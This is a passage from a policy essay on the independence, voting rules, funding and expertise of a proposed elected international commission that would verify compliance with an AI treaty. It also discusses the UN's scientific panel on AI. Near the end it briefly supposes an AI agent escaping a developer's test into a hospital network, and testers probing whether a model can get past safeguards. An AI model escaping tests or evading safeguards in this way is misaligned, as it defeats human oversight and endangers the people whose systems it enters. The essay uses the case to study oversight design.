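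The last part of the argument relies on members serving in a personal capacity, but outsiders cannot see whether they take instructions. The scientific panel has the same rule, yet Ukraine abstained from the vote on its members because of a Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news. An expert who needs the government's nomination for another term may also guess what it wants without being told. Studies have found some signs that international judges favour their own countries.

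The commission as a whole can be impartial even if a few members are not. It helps if members stay out of reviews of their own countries, as members of the Human Rights Committee do. With 18 members present, one member loyal to their government would have to persuade nine others to reach a majority. This protects the commission well against a single government but less well against an alliance, because a dozen members from friendly countries could share the same sympathies without any of them taking instructions.

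### Does independence make international bodies effective?

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argued that independence is often a handicap for international courts, whereas the argument so far has assumed that it is desirable.

They argue that two states would let an outsider settle a dispute because each knows things about its own conduct that the other does not, and a neutral third party can help them avoid a damaging conflict. No world police force will make the loser comply, so it will do so only if losing the chance to use such tribunals in future would be worse than complying. Arbitrators whom the two states pick for a single case know that neither will use them again if they seem biased, so they look for a ruling that both sides can accept. Permanent judges have secure terms and a steady supply of cases. This leaves them free to follow their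 own ideals or favour states outside the dispute, and governments may respond by ignoring them.

To test this, Posner and Yoo scored tribunals from zero to five, with one point for each of these features: compulsory jurisdiction, no guaranteed judge from a state in the dispute, permanence, fixed terms for judges, and a right for other states to intervene. They then compared the scores with how often states used each tribunal and complied with its rulings.

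Traditional arbitration scored zero, and they classed it as effective. So did the dispute panels of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade system that the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced in 1995. They could also compare cases within one institution, the International Court of Justice. States fully complied with 40% of its judgments where its jurisdiction was compulsory, for which the court scored four, and with 72% where they had consented to a specific case or under a specific treaty, for which it scored two.

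Three tribunals did not fit Posner and Yoo's argument. The European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights each scored four for independence, with full compliance of 82% and 80%. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, scored five, with 66%. Posner and Yoo set the European courts aside because they work within a political community that can enforce rulings and correct mistakes, much as a country can. They also argued that the WTO system had done no better than GATT had in its later years. This left them with a "weak thesis" that independence and effectiveness are unrelated, and a "strong thesis" that independence makes tribunals less effective.

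In *Why States Create International Tribunals* (2005), Helfer and Slaughter objected most to Posner and Yoo's choice of cases. They counted at least 15 international courts that Posner and Yoo had left out, all independent on the same scale. Posner and Yoo had also ignored nearly all of the roughly 50 bodies that review states' conduct without issuing binding judgments. That group includes the human rights committees, the bodies most like an elected AI commission.

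Posner and Yoo's table left out the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and showed only the related court, with a full compliance rate of 4%. The commission had published 62 decisions in the three years to 2003. States had fully complied in five cases (8%) and partly complied in 29, and the other 28 were still pending. The commission's full compliance rate was also low, but states had done at least some of what it asked in more than half of its cases, even though it can only make recommendations.

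Helfer and Slaughter also questioned whether compliance is the right measure. States can comply perfectly with a court that applies an easy treaty without changing their behaviour, while states that defy many rulings on a demanding treaty may still change theirs a great deal. The compliance figures are also uncertain. Helfer and Slaughter cite a count of 14 International Court of Justice cases filed since 1987, in which states had complied fully in nine and partly in five, a much better record than Posner and Yoo's 40%.

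Their hardest question for Posner and Yoo was why governments kept creating independent tribunals if these were a bad idea. More than 80% of the cases that international tribunals had heard by 2002 dated from the previous 13 years, and the rise was steepest at the two European courts. This growth shows that states wanted such tribunals, though not that the tribunals worked.

Helfer and Slaughter argue that a government gains by binding itself, because its promises are more credible if an independent body is likely to detect and declare a breach. Other states may then retaliate or refuse future agreements, and people at home may press the government to comply. A tribunal that yielded to government pressure would add no credibility. States therefore accept independent judges but keep some control through appointments, budgets and the wording of treaties, an arrangement Helfer and Slaughter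 call "constrained independence".

They expect independence to be most useful where a treaty requires large changes in behaviour, or where two states' conduct harms others. In their example of a dispute over migratory fish, an arbitrator who wants to please both sides may let both overfish, at the expense of every other country that shares the stock. Frontier AI fits both conditions. If the United States and China chose their own arbitrator, the two states might settle on a level of risk that suited them but endangered everyone else.

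Later evidence has not settled the matter, though some of it supports Helfer and Slaughter. *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014), by Helfer and the political scientist Erik Voeten, compared the European Court of Human Rights' rulings on gay and transgender rights with national laws across Europe. It found that a judgment against one country made reform more likely in others too. A compliance rate would not capture this effect. But the finding comes from Europe, where Posner and Yoo already expected independent courts to do well.

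The history of the WTO's Appellate Body looks more like what Posner and Yoo feared. The United States complained that the body's members had exceeded their powers, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear appeals. The most independent tribunal on Posner and Yoo's scale had stopped working because one powerful state no longer accepted it. In 2020, however, the European Union, China and several other WTO members agreed on a substitute appeal procedure, so many governments still wanted independent review.

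None of these studies measured a body quite like the reference design. The design would score at least four out of five on Posner and Yoo's scale, since it is permanent, has fixed terms, covers every party and guarantees no state a seat. The scale does not account for its members' dependence on their governments for renomination and on other jobs for their income. A commission that only publishes findings also gives governments less to fear than a court whose judgments bind them. For the clearance problem, Helfer and Slaughter have the better argument, because a rival has no reason to believe a commission that the state under examination controls. Posner and Yoo's warning concerns a different problem, whether that state will tolerate a commission it cannot control.

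### Agents and trustees

The political scientist Karen Alter, whom Helfer and Slaughter quote, distinguishes between delegating a task to an agent and delegating it to a trustee. A government picks an agent for technical skill and shared aims, and expects the agent to carry out its wishes. It picks a trustee for a reputation that others respect, and expects the trustee to use independent judgment on behalf of the intended beneficiaries. The trustee's views may be quite different from the government's, which can be part of the reason for choosing that trustee.

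The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that an agent who has to follow a politician's directions cannot make that politician's promises more believable. For a body such as the European Commission, he thought the members' preferences should differ systematically from those of the governments that appoint them. Helfer and Slaughter ask less of judges, who in their view need only hold states to what they signed.

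In the reference design, a member would be part trustee and part agent. The rule against instructions is meant for a trustee, but the renewable term gives the member a reason to behave like an agent, at least in the year before an election. Governments may like this ambiguity, since each wants its own member to be an agent and other countries' members to be trustees.

Some tasks need a trustee more than others. An agent can count declared chips if anyone can check the count. But rivals will never see the evidence used to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, so they need to trust the person who makes that judgment.

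### One state, one vote

Equal votes would give the two leading AI powers very little weight. If a treaty had 100 parties, the United States and China would together hold 2% of the votes. If every party voted, they would need the support of 49 other states to elect even one member.

The United States and China have both refused to submit to international judges in cases that mattered to them. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, after the court took up Nicaragua's case against it. China stayed away from the arbitration that the Philippines started over the South China Sea, and rejected the 2016 award. But both countries belong to the drug convention and accept the role of its elected board. They also joined the WTO, whose panels can rule against them, because membership brought large trade benefits. Past behaviour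 suggests that they can accept losing a vote when the stakes are moderate or the treaty gives them something they want, but the stakes would be higher in an order to delay a leading AI model.

The American objection is partly about competence. IPS Journal reports that Kratsios told the Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand". This would be a fair complaint if 98 governments were voting on a technical threshold. It is weaker against an elected commission, because states with no AI industry can still vote for experts, including American and Chinese ones, although the reference design does not guarantee that they will.

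Washington also dislikes the UN itself. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer an agency within the UN, but that the options should stay open so that nobody rejects the plan just because of the UN link. His co-sponsor, Støre, hoped that the G7 and the G20 would also take up the issue, since they are more focused. These smaller groups might suit the United States better, but China is not in the G7, and most countries are in neither.

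The parties could try to win over the United States and China by changing the voting rules to reserve a seat on the commission for a national of each. The other states would probably accept this, since they would still fill 16 of the 18 seats, and some drafts of AI treaties already reserve places for leading states on a governing council. But the 1994 agreement on seabed mining in effect set aside a place for the United States on the Seabed Authority's Council, and the country still has not joined the law of the sea convention. A guaranteed seat would also weaken the member's claim to serve as an individual, because people would see it as the American or the Chinese seat.

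Weighted votes would give the two powers more influence over the other seats as well. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by members' economic size. The United States has roughly 16% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can veto them.

For AI, the obvious basis for voting weight would be computing power, but the United States and China would want different formulas. Suppose the treaty divided half of the voting weight equally among 100 parties and the other half by computing power, of which the United States had an illustrative 70% and China 15%. The United States would then hold 35.5% of the votes and China 8%. If electing a member required two thirds of the votes, the United States could block any candidate alone, but China could not. China and developing countries that had asked for equal treatment would be unlikely to sign such a treaty.

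A double majority looks more promising. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, uses one. Its parties can tighten its controls by a two-thirds vote, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. An AI treaty could require a candidate to win a majority of all the parties and a majority of the states with frontier developers. If there were only two such states, each could veto any candidate.

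This would bring the commission closer to the arbitrators whom Posner and Yoo favour, because either rival could keep out anyone it distrusted. The general vote would protect other states from a private bargain between Washington and Beijing. But by rejecting each other's candidates, the two could leave seats empty for years, as the United States did at the WTO. Keeping sitting members in office until their successors were elected would reduce that danger, though it would also let a power that liked the existing members keep them by blocking replacements.

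A different voting rule could apply to the findings. In the OECD's reviews of how countries fight bribery abroad, a technical body prepares each assessment and the member states approve it by consensus minus one, according to IPS Journal. The country under review therefore cannot block the result alone, but it can with one ally. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China could each easily find one, so adverse findings against them would be rare, though any that passed would be very hard to dismiss.

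Even with these concessions, agreement looks distant. The American and Chinese governments were both absent from the AI for Good Global Commission in July, although it has no regulatory power. Stokel-Walker reported that at the same summit Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, judged binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

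### A citizens' assembly instead

An elected commission gets its legitimacy from governments, many of which did not win a free election themselves. Landemore instead proposes a global citizens' assembly drawn directly from the public and independent of AI developers and national governments. Its members, chosen by lottery, would hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. The assembly's claim to speak for the public would depend on how closely its members resemble the population.

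She has been making the case for some time. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) drew on traditions of direct participation from Swiss open-air assemblies to Brazilian participatory budgeting. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, spring 2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject.

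Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) gives the most detailed version. The process would start with an online consultation through the big AI platforms, which already reach hundreds of millions of people. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement of what people want from AI and what it should never do. Participants would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text.

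There is evidence that large groups can deliberate this way. In 2022 Meta, with researchers at Stanford, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. The subject was much easier than a limit on AI training, and Meta's competitors did not have to accept the outcome.

Landemore accepts that the people who use AI platforms may not represent humanity and that a text based on their answers would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, which often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent in 88 countries. Models that summarise the world's opinions could distort them. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their assistants in mainland China, so the opening consultation would miss much of the country unless Chinese developers ran their own part of it. The later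 stages would need the Chinese government to let organisers choose citizens by lot and let those citizens speak freely.

She does not expect the resulting text to bind states as a treaty does. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She also suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips. But governments would decide whether to impose those penalties, so the assembly would still depend on them for any practical effect.

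Unlike elected commissioners, the assembly's members would not need a government to renominate them, so rivals would have less reason to suspect them of suppressing a finding. But they would need expert help to read a developer's logs. They would catch only the breaches their advisers caught, and a sceptical government would question who had chosen those advisers.

The assembly might be more useful for questions about values. Chip engineers are no better qualified than anyone else to decide how much risk to the public is acceptable in exchange for a medical breakthrough. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to consult anybody. It could also judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. An elected commission could apply these limits and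 submit its own conduct to the assembly's review.

That arrangement would give the commission some public backing that governments could not withdraw at the next election. It would do less to win over the US government, because Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly, and the Trump administration has already objected to a UN panel that only writes reports.

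## Independence from the governments that nominate and elect

A government can influence a member of an elected commission without ever giving an instruction. It can nominate someone who already agrees with it, refuse to renominate a member whose votes annoyed it, or leave the secretariat short of money. Independence is therefore best divided into four separate things:

- freedom from instruction, which means that nobody may tell a member how to vote;
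- security of tenure, which means that nobody can end a member's service, or deny a further term, because of a vote;
- control of staff and budget, which means that the commission picks the people who work for it and that no single government can cut off its money;
- absence of personal interest, which means that a member has no job, investment or hope of a future post that depends on the outcome.

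The reference design fully provides only freedom from instruction. Renewable terms weaken security of tenure, and other bodies control the staff and budget. Nearly every part-time member also has another employer, which may be a ministry, a state university or an AI company.

### From nomination to retirement

Governments have the most influence at the start, because they usually choose their candidates in private. A ministry may ask people it knows and send one name to the UN without disclosing whom else it considered. The Geneva Academy's *Promoting Quality, Independent and Diverse Treaty Body Membership* examined the 172 experts on the UN's ten human rights treaty bodies and called for a formal, open selection process. But formal rules may not be enough. Groups of lawyers in each country, rather than governments, officially nominate candidates for the International Court of Justice, but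 a candidate without the government's active support has almost no chance of being elected.

Governments can trade votes in the election. Diplomats at the UN fill many seats every year, so one government might support another's candidate for an AI commission in return for support in an election to a shipping council. Neither government has to consider whether the candidates are qualified. The ballot is secret, so either could break its promise and nobody could prove it, but diplomats who expect to trade again have a reason to keep their word.

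Campaigners have tried to make the candidates' own qualities count for more. The GQUAL Campaign's *Promoting Transparency, Independence, Gender and Geographical Balance* describes a public dialogue that several organisations held with the candidates before the 2026 elections to the Human Rights Committee, though states were free to ignore what they heard.

Once elected, a member may start to think about the next election. European governments argued about this danger in 1951 while designing the court that became the European Union's Court of Justice. France proposed six-year renewable terms. The Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, objected that judges would depend on the goodwill of ministers and asked for nine years instead. France won, and the court's judges still serve renewable six-year terms.

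A mid-career commissioner who doesn't want another term may still hope to run a national safety institute or become an ambassador, and the home government often decides who gets such posts.

Governments can also weaken the whole commission by withholding funds, without pressuring any individual member. Under the UN Charter, a state keeps its General Assembly vote until its unpaid contributions reach two full years' dues. In 2025 the UN was so short of cash that it cancelled sessions of some human rights committees. Their members were still free from instruction, but they had fewer meetings in which to question governments.

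### How elected experts and judges have behaved

Governments have many ways to put pressure on elected experts, but Carraro (2019), in *Electing the Experts*, found the level of independent expertise on the UN human rights committees "surprisingly high" for bodies that emerge from such a political election. She suggests thinking of each committee as a group, which may keep some independence from the states that elected it. Her evidence, a survey and 40 interviews, records how people rate the members, so it can't show how a member with close government ties would have voted without those ties.

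How people see the members still affects credibility. In Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*, Carraro reports that visible differences in members' expertise and independence damage the committees' reputation, and that people see academics as more objective than members with closer ties to a government. Dr Reiners, another researcher she mentions, made a similar point about members' careers, apparently referring to one former Egyptian ambassador.

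Votes are better evidence of how members behave. Each country has one judge on the European Court of Human Rights, who normally sits in cases against that country, and dissenting judges are named. Researchers can therefore compare the accused country's judge with colleagues who heard the same case. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten used a dataset of these dissents and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, but none that judges systematically voted along cultural or geopolitical lines. Judges' own convictions mattered most, with some consistently readier than others to defer to governments. Judges from former socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments and by other former socialist ones.

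Governments can also influence a court without instructing its judges, by choosing judges whose convictions already suit them. Voeten's earlier study of dissents, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, placed the judges on a scale from restraint to activism. Neither their legal cultures nor their countries' human rights records explained where they stood. Governments that favoured European integration, or hoped to join the European Union, tended to appoint more activist judges.

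The Human Rights Committee is closer to the reference design. The legal scholar Vera Shikhelman hand-coded its members' votes on individual complaints and compared them with the members' backgrounds. Members stay out of cases against their own countries, so she could not test for loyalty to a home government as directly as Voeten did, but she could test whether members favoured states similar to their own. *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee* found some geographical and political patterns. The strongest, according to *Diversity and Decision-Making* (Shikhelman 2017), was that Western members sided with states from their own region in immigration cases. On most issues, a member's background had no significant influence.

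Members' votes might also reflect the values of their home countries. Shikhelman (2023) tested whether members value a right more because they have experienced it themselves, or act as agents who promote their states' approach to human rights, and found little general support for either idea. Shikhelman (2025), in *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds*, found no strong evidence that a country's record on a right affected how its member voted on that right. But members from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, were more likely than others to vote for the state. This was most noticeable in immigration and asylum cases, and she thinks these members may sometimes be protecting their countries' interests.

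Shared interests among countries could explain this pattern even if members receive no instructions from their governments. If the Committee rules that Denmark may not deport someone to a certain country, Sweden will find similar deportations harder to defend, so a Swedish member has a stake in the Danish case. An AI commission could easily face the same problem. If it found that one government should have made its developer isolate a test, costs would rise in every country with similar developers, and members from those countries might be inclined to excuse the accused state.

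Voeten's result about judges' beliefs probably applies to a technical commission too, because experts disagree about the dangers of AI at least as much as judges disagree about deference to governments, and a ministry can look up a candidate's published views before nominating them. The result about careers may apply even more strongly, because a judge in Strasbourg has a full-time salary for years, while a part-time commissioner returns to another job after every session.

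The reassuring result about geopolitics is harder to rely on for an AI commission. Individuals bring most cases at the European court, and those cases matter little to other governments. An AI commission might make only a few findings a year, several of them about the United States or China, and their allies would care about the result. But a member who denied that computer logs showed a breach would have to defend that view to colleagues who could read the same logs.

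### The judicial trilemma

A government can punish a member for a vote more easily if it knows how the member voted. The legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack built their "judicial trilemma" on this point. They argue that a court can maximise at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. Independence is judges' freedom to decide cases on the facts and the law. Accountability means structural checks on judges, above all the need for reappointment or re-election. Transparency means that outsiders can tell how each judge voted. Dunoff and Pollack drew on interviews with 19 current and former judges at four international courts.

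A judge who wants a second term has a reason to vote as the home government would like if that government can refuse the term and see how the judge voted. The court can protect the judge's independence by hiding the votes, which reduces transparency, or by abolishing second terms, which reduces accountability.

| Court | Term | Individual votes | Value most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
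| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Published, with named dissents | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Published, with named dissents | Independence |

Anonymous dissents do not always protect judges from governments that dislike their rulings. Members of the WTO's Appellate Body served four-year terms, renewable once, and any dissents were anonymous. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for the Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, complaining about rulings in cases he had helped decide. Only three members heard each appeal, so a government that disliked a ruling could narrow responsibility to a few people.

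Critics have also questioned whether the trade-off is so strict. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* summarises one reply, which draws on courts in Latin America. In Colombia and Venezuela, rules meant to secure independence could fail when governments or criminals were determined to pressure judges. In Costa Rica and Argentina, courts gained some independence despite strong accountability features. So the trilemma describes the incentives that rules create, but it can't be used to predict how a particular court will behave.

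The reference design makes members accountable through renewable terms, so it would have to choose between independence and transparency. If the commission published votes by name, a member who voted against a major ally might have to justify that vote to their foreign ministry a few months before asking it for renomination. If votes were secret, rival states could not check whether members from allied countries voted together, which is probably what they would most want to know.

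The commission could publish vote totals without names, but this would only partly hide how members voted. A unanimous total reveals everyone's vote, and a member who wants to please a government can tell it how they voted. Single terms, with each member's votes published, would reassure rival governments more, because they could check for blocs and members would have no renomination to lose. But governments would have little control over a member who turned out to be lazy or incompetent.

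### What seven loyal members could do

The damage loyal members can do depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose a state has broken the treaty and a finding needs ten of the 18 votes. Suppose also that each member who decides freely has an 80% chance of recognising the breach, independently of the others. If all 18 decide freely, the finding fails only when at least nine miss the breach, so it passes about 99.6% of the time.

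If seven members always vote no to protect the state, the finding needs ten votes from the other 11, so no more than one of them can miss the breach. The chance that all 11 recognise it is 0.8¹¹, or about 8.6%. The chance that exactly one misses it is 11 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 23.6%. The finding therefore passes only about 32% of the time.

| Members who always vote no | Members who decide freely | Chance that a correct finding passes |
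|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 17 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 93.9% |
| 5 | 13 | 74.7% |
| 7 | 11 | 32.2% |
| 9 | 9 | 0% |

One loyal member makes almost no difference, which fits Carraro's idea that a committee can be more independent than some of its members. With seven loyal members, the commission catches about a third of real breaches. That is close to the 30% rate in the earlier example, where a clearance barely reduced a rival's doubts.

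A bloc could also cause the commission to find a compliant state in breach. Suppose each member who decides freely has a 20% chance of wrongly seeing a breach. If all 18 decide freely, the chance of a false finding is about 0.1%. If seven hostile members always vote to find a breach, only three of the other 11 have to be mistaken, and the chance rises to about 38%.

A bloc of seven is plausible, since seven members' countries could easily belong to the same military alliance or depend on the same chip supplier. The calculation also overestimates the commission's reliability by assuming that free members make their mistakes independently. They would all read the same file, and if a ministry had removed the important logs from it, most of them would probably miss the breach.

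### The UN's scientific panel on AI

Countries have already disagreed about how independent the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should be from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative and governance guidance and to have a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Each side's position served its own interests, because open competition for seats favours countries whose researchers are already well known.

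Governments found it easier to agree on keeping large technology companies at a distance. They also wanted to limit the UN's role to administration and logistics, because its agencies compete for mandates and donors' money. But developed and developing countries could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in August 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

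The resolution did not specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a meeting of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest and report approval. The AI panel has no such meeting above it, so it has more freedom but also started work without settled rules.

The General Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's whole list of 40 names at once, on 12 February 2026. This prevented governments from trading votes seat by seat, but also kept them from rejecting individual candidates. Ukraine, for example, supported the panel but abstained on the whole list because it objected to one candidate, the Russian nominee, who its representative said managed a leading state-owned bank (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026).

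The United States made a much broader objection, that the UN had exceeded its mandate. Its representative urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Better rules on conflicts of interest would not have answered this objection.

Other governments supported the panel, though some also said what it should do. China's representative wanted it to treat help for countries with less capacity as a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and several other countries, called on the members to uphold the panel's independence. Britain asked them to agree on and publish their own procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The members' three-year terms began the same day, and they first met on 3 March.

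The panel's preliminary report, published in July, did not settle these doubts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that neither the report nor the panel's organisational documents explained how the panel would remain independent of states and industry. They wrote that it was unclear whether the panel set its own agenda or whether governments could filter what it published. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider that body's sharpest independence problem.

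Tucker and colleagues were more specific in criticizing the panel's funding. The panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It did not say how much each had given or on what conditions, and it published no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture, and they do not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members, but they want readers to be able to check for themselves.

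Even the location of the secretariat is contentious. According to Oweke, governments wanted to draw on several agencies rather than give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The secretariat is now in that office anyway, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the panel's scientific work because the office has its own policy aims.

They also criticise the report for smoothing over disagreement. It notes that "no member endorses every point" but does not say which points divided the members. This looks like a case of the trilemma, since naming dissenters could expose them to pressure from governments or employers. But the panel could set out the competing views, and the evidence for each, without saying who holds them.

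Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not an opponent of the idea. McNeil (2026) is more sceptical in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, writing that the panel's claims to independence "require further substantiation". He also doubts that its work can be purely scientific, because what counts as a risk or an opportunity is partly a political question. If he is right, even a body made up entirely of independent scientists would have to make political choices. A treaty commission would have less of this problem if states had already defined a breach in the treaty.

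### Safeguards and their record

Negotiators could strengthen the reference design with protections that already exist elsewhere. The simplest is a single long term. The European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year ones in 2010, and judges at the International Criminal Court also serve nine years without re-election. Voeten's result about insecure careers, which came from the period of renewable terms, is a reason to expect a single term to help. A single term would not stop a member from hoping for a government job afterwards.

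A technical expert's knowledge of AI could be out of date well before the end of a nine-year term. A single six-year term might be a reasonable compromise. With a third of the seats up for election every two years, six would be vacant at a time instead of nine, so no alliance could win seven seats in one election. Powerful states may dislike single terms because they could no longer use reappointments to apply pressure, as the United States did at the WTO to object to rulings.

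Independent vetting addresses the weakness at the nomination stage. Since 2015, human rights organisations have convened an independent panel to assess candidates for the Inter-American Commission and Court of Human Rights. In 2017 the panel criticised Argentina's candidate for the commission, Carlos de Casas, and states did not elect him. Human rights groups had also campaigned against him, so the panel's influence is unclear. The panel has no official power, so states can ignore it.

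The states parties to the International Criminal Court set up a nine-member advisory committee that interviews candidates for judge and reports on their qualifications. Its early reports gave states limited help in choosing, because the committee found most candidates qualified and said little about how they compared. Before the 2020 election, the states parties asked for more thorough assessments, but they can still elect a candidate the committee rates poorly.

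The European Union's vetting has had more effect. A seven-member panel has assessed every candidate for the EU's courts since 2010, and governments have generally dropped those it rejected. The appointment rules probably help, since every member government must agree to a judge's appointment and a bad report gives any of them a reason to refuse. If states elected an AI commission by majority vote, no single government could block a candidate. The treaty could instead bar candidates who failed the vetting from standing. Governments would then argue about who should sit on the vetting panel, though its members would never have to rule on a breach of the treaty.

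Recusal, in which a member stays out of a case, protects against obvious conflicts of interest, but its effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose one of the seven loyal members in the earlier example comes from the accused country and steps aside. If a finding still needs ten votes, the recusal changes nothing, because an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If a finding needs a majority of those voting, nine of 17 votes are enough, and the chance of a correct finding rises from 32% to about 62%. The other six loyal members would still vote, since nobody can exclude every member whose country is friendly with the accused country.

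UN human rights committees have tried to define conflicts of interest more widely. Their chairpersons met in Addis Ababa in June 2012 to discuss and adopt common guidelines, with the United Nations' *Background information on enhancing and strengthening the expertise and independence* (2012) as a preparatory paper. According to ISHR, a human rights organisation, the guidelines set out principles and practical steps for keeping members neutral. They cover the appearance of a conflict as well as a real one, but each committee has to apply them to its own members.

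These rules can work well only if a commission knows its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues describe three approaches to disclosure. The European Medicines Agency publishes members' forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, while IPCC authors make confidential declarations to a standing committee. For the AI panel, Tucker and colleagues recommend public, itemised declarations, a standing committee and recusal rules.

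An AI commission would have good reason to publish its members' disclosure forms, because a rival government is unlikely to trust a confidential review. The forms would reveal a member's shares or ministry salary but not an informal agreement about the member's next job, so the treaty might also ban members from working for a government or an AI developer for, say, two years after they leave.

Tucker and colleagues suggest protecting the budget by having donors pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. A treaty could go further and fix each party's contribution for several years at a time. The commission would also need more money than the reference design implies, because few qualified people would accept part-time, unpaid work that restricted their next job. Full-time salaries for 18 members would cost the states little, but governments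 might still refuse to pay them, as the Human Rights Committee's one-dollar honorarium suggests.

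## Expertise and dependence on AI developers

Better pay would attract more candidates, but governments would still have to decide what candidates should know. An AI commission needs expertise in testing models to produce evidence, judging evidence, and applying the law.

A single case can require all these kinds of expertise. Suppose again that an AI agent has escaped from a developer's test and entered a hospital network. A testing team runs the model in a sealed copy of that network to see whether it can get past the safeguards the developer described. A security specialist compares the results with the developer's logs and decides whether the government's explanation is plausible. A lawyer works out what the treaty required of the government and whether it did enough.

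Part-time members could supply the legal expertise. Law professors and former judges do similar work on the Human Rights Committee, and a treaty's text doesn't change between sessions. Part-time members could also do much of the judging, as long as some of them keep up with the field by working with frontier systems in their main jobs.

Testing needs permanent staff. Testers write the software that gives a model its task, run the test many times, read what the model did, and try again if the model failed for a trivial reason such as a missing password. They need weeks without interruption, and it helps if they tested the previous model too. If 18 members each gave the commission six weeks a year, they would provide 108 weeks of work, about as much as two full-time employees.

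### What testing requires

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, shows what serious testing requires. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Developers let it test leading models before release and give it privileged access to their development methods, though British law doesn't require them to.

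Most governments could afford something more like Canada's institute, which started in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. At C$10 million a year, its budget is about a twelfth of the British institute's.

An AI agent with more computing power can work for longer and make more attempts, so a test that stops after 100 attempts may clear a model that would have broken into the system on its 500th. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

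A commissioner who has never tested a model may accept a test result that shows no problems without asking how much computing power the testers used. At least a few of the 18 members should therefore have tested models themselves.

### Experts with ties to developers

Most people who have helped build frontier models did so at one of the few companies that make them. Some academics also depend on these companies for research grants or early access to models. Even the British institute recruits from developers. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their experience improves the institute's tests, but a Chinese developer might doubt that former OpenAI managers would treat it and OpenAI equally.

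A treaty could bar anyone with a current tie to a developer from the commission. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider. A ban on current employees would exclude the people who know how developers train their latest models and which tests they tend to skip. If the ban also covered grants and free access to models, it would exclude many of the academics who could replace those employees.

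A cooling-off period would let former employees of AI developers join the commission after a wait, but they would lose touch with the newest systems in the meantime. With a two-year wait, a researcher who left a developer in December 2024 could join now, but would never have worked on the models in the 2026 incidents. Knowledge of how training works, or of how companies make decisions about safety, stays useful for longer. Former employees may still have a conflict of interest after the wait if they hold shares in the company, which can be hard to sell if it is private.

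Disclosure preserves the most knowledge on the commission because nobody has to leave, but it does not remove any conflicts of interest, so members would still have to recuse themselves from some cases. If only six members understood how developers train models and five of them had worked for OpenAI, those recusals would leave one such expert in a case about OpenAI.

The commission could also borrow staff from developers for a year or so. They would bring the most recent knowledge, but they would expect to return to their company and might hesitate to embarrass it. A competitor's engineers would have an incentive to embarrass the company under examination, which would not want them to see its secrets.

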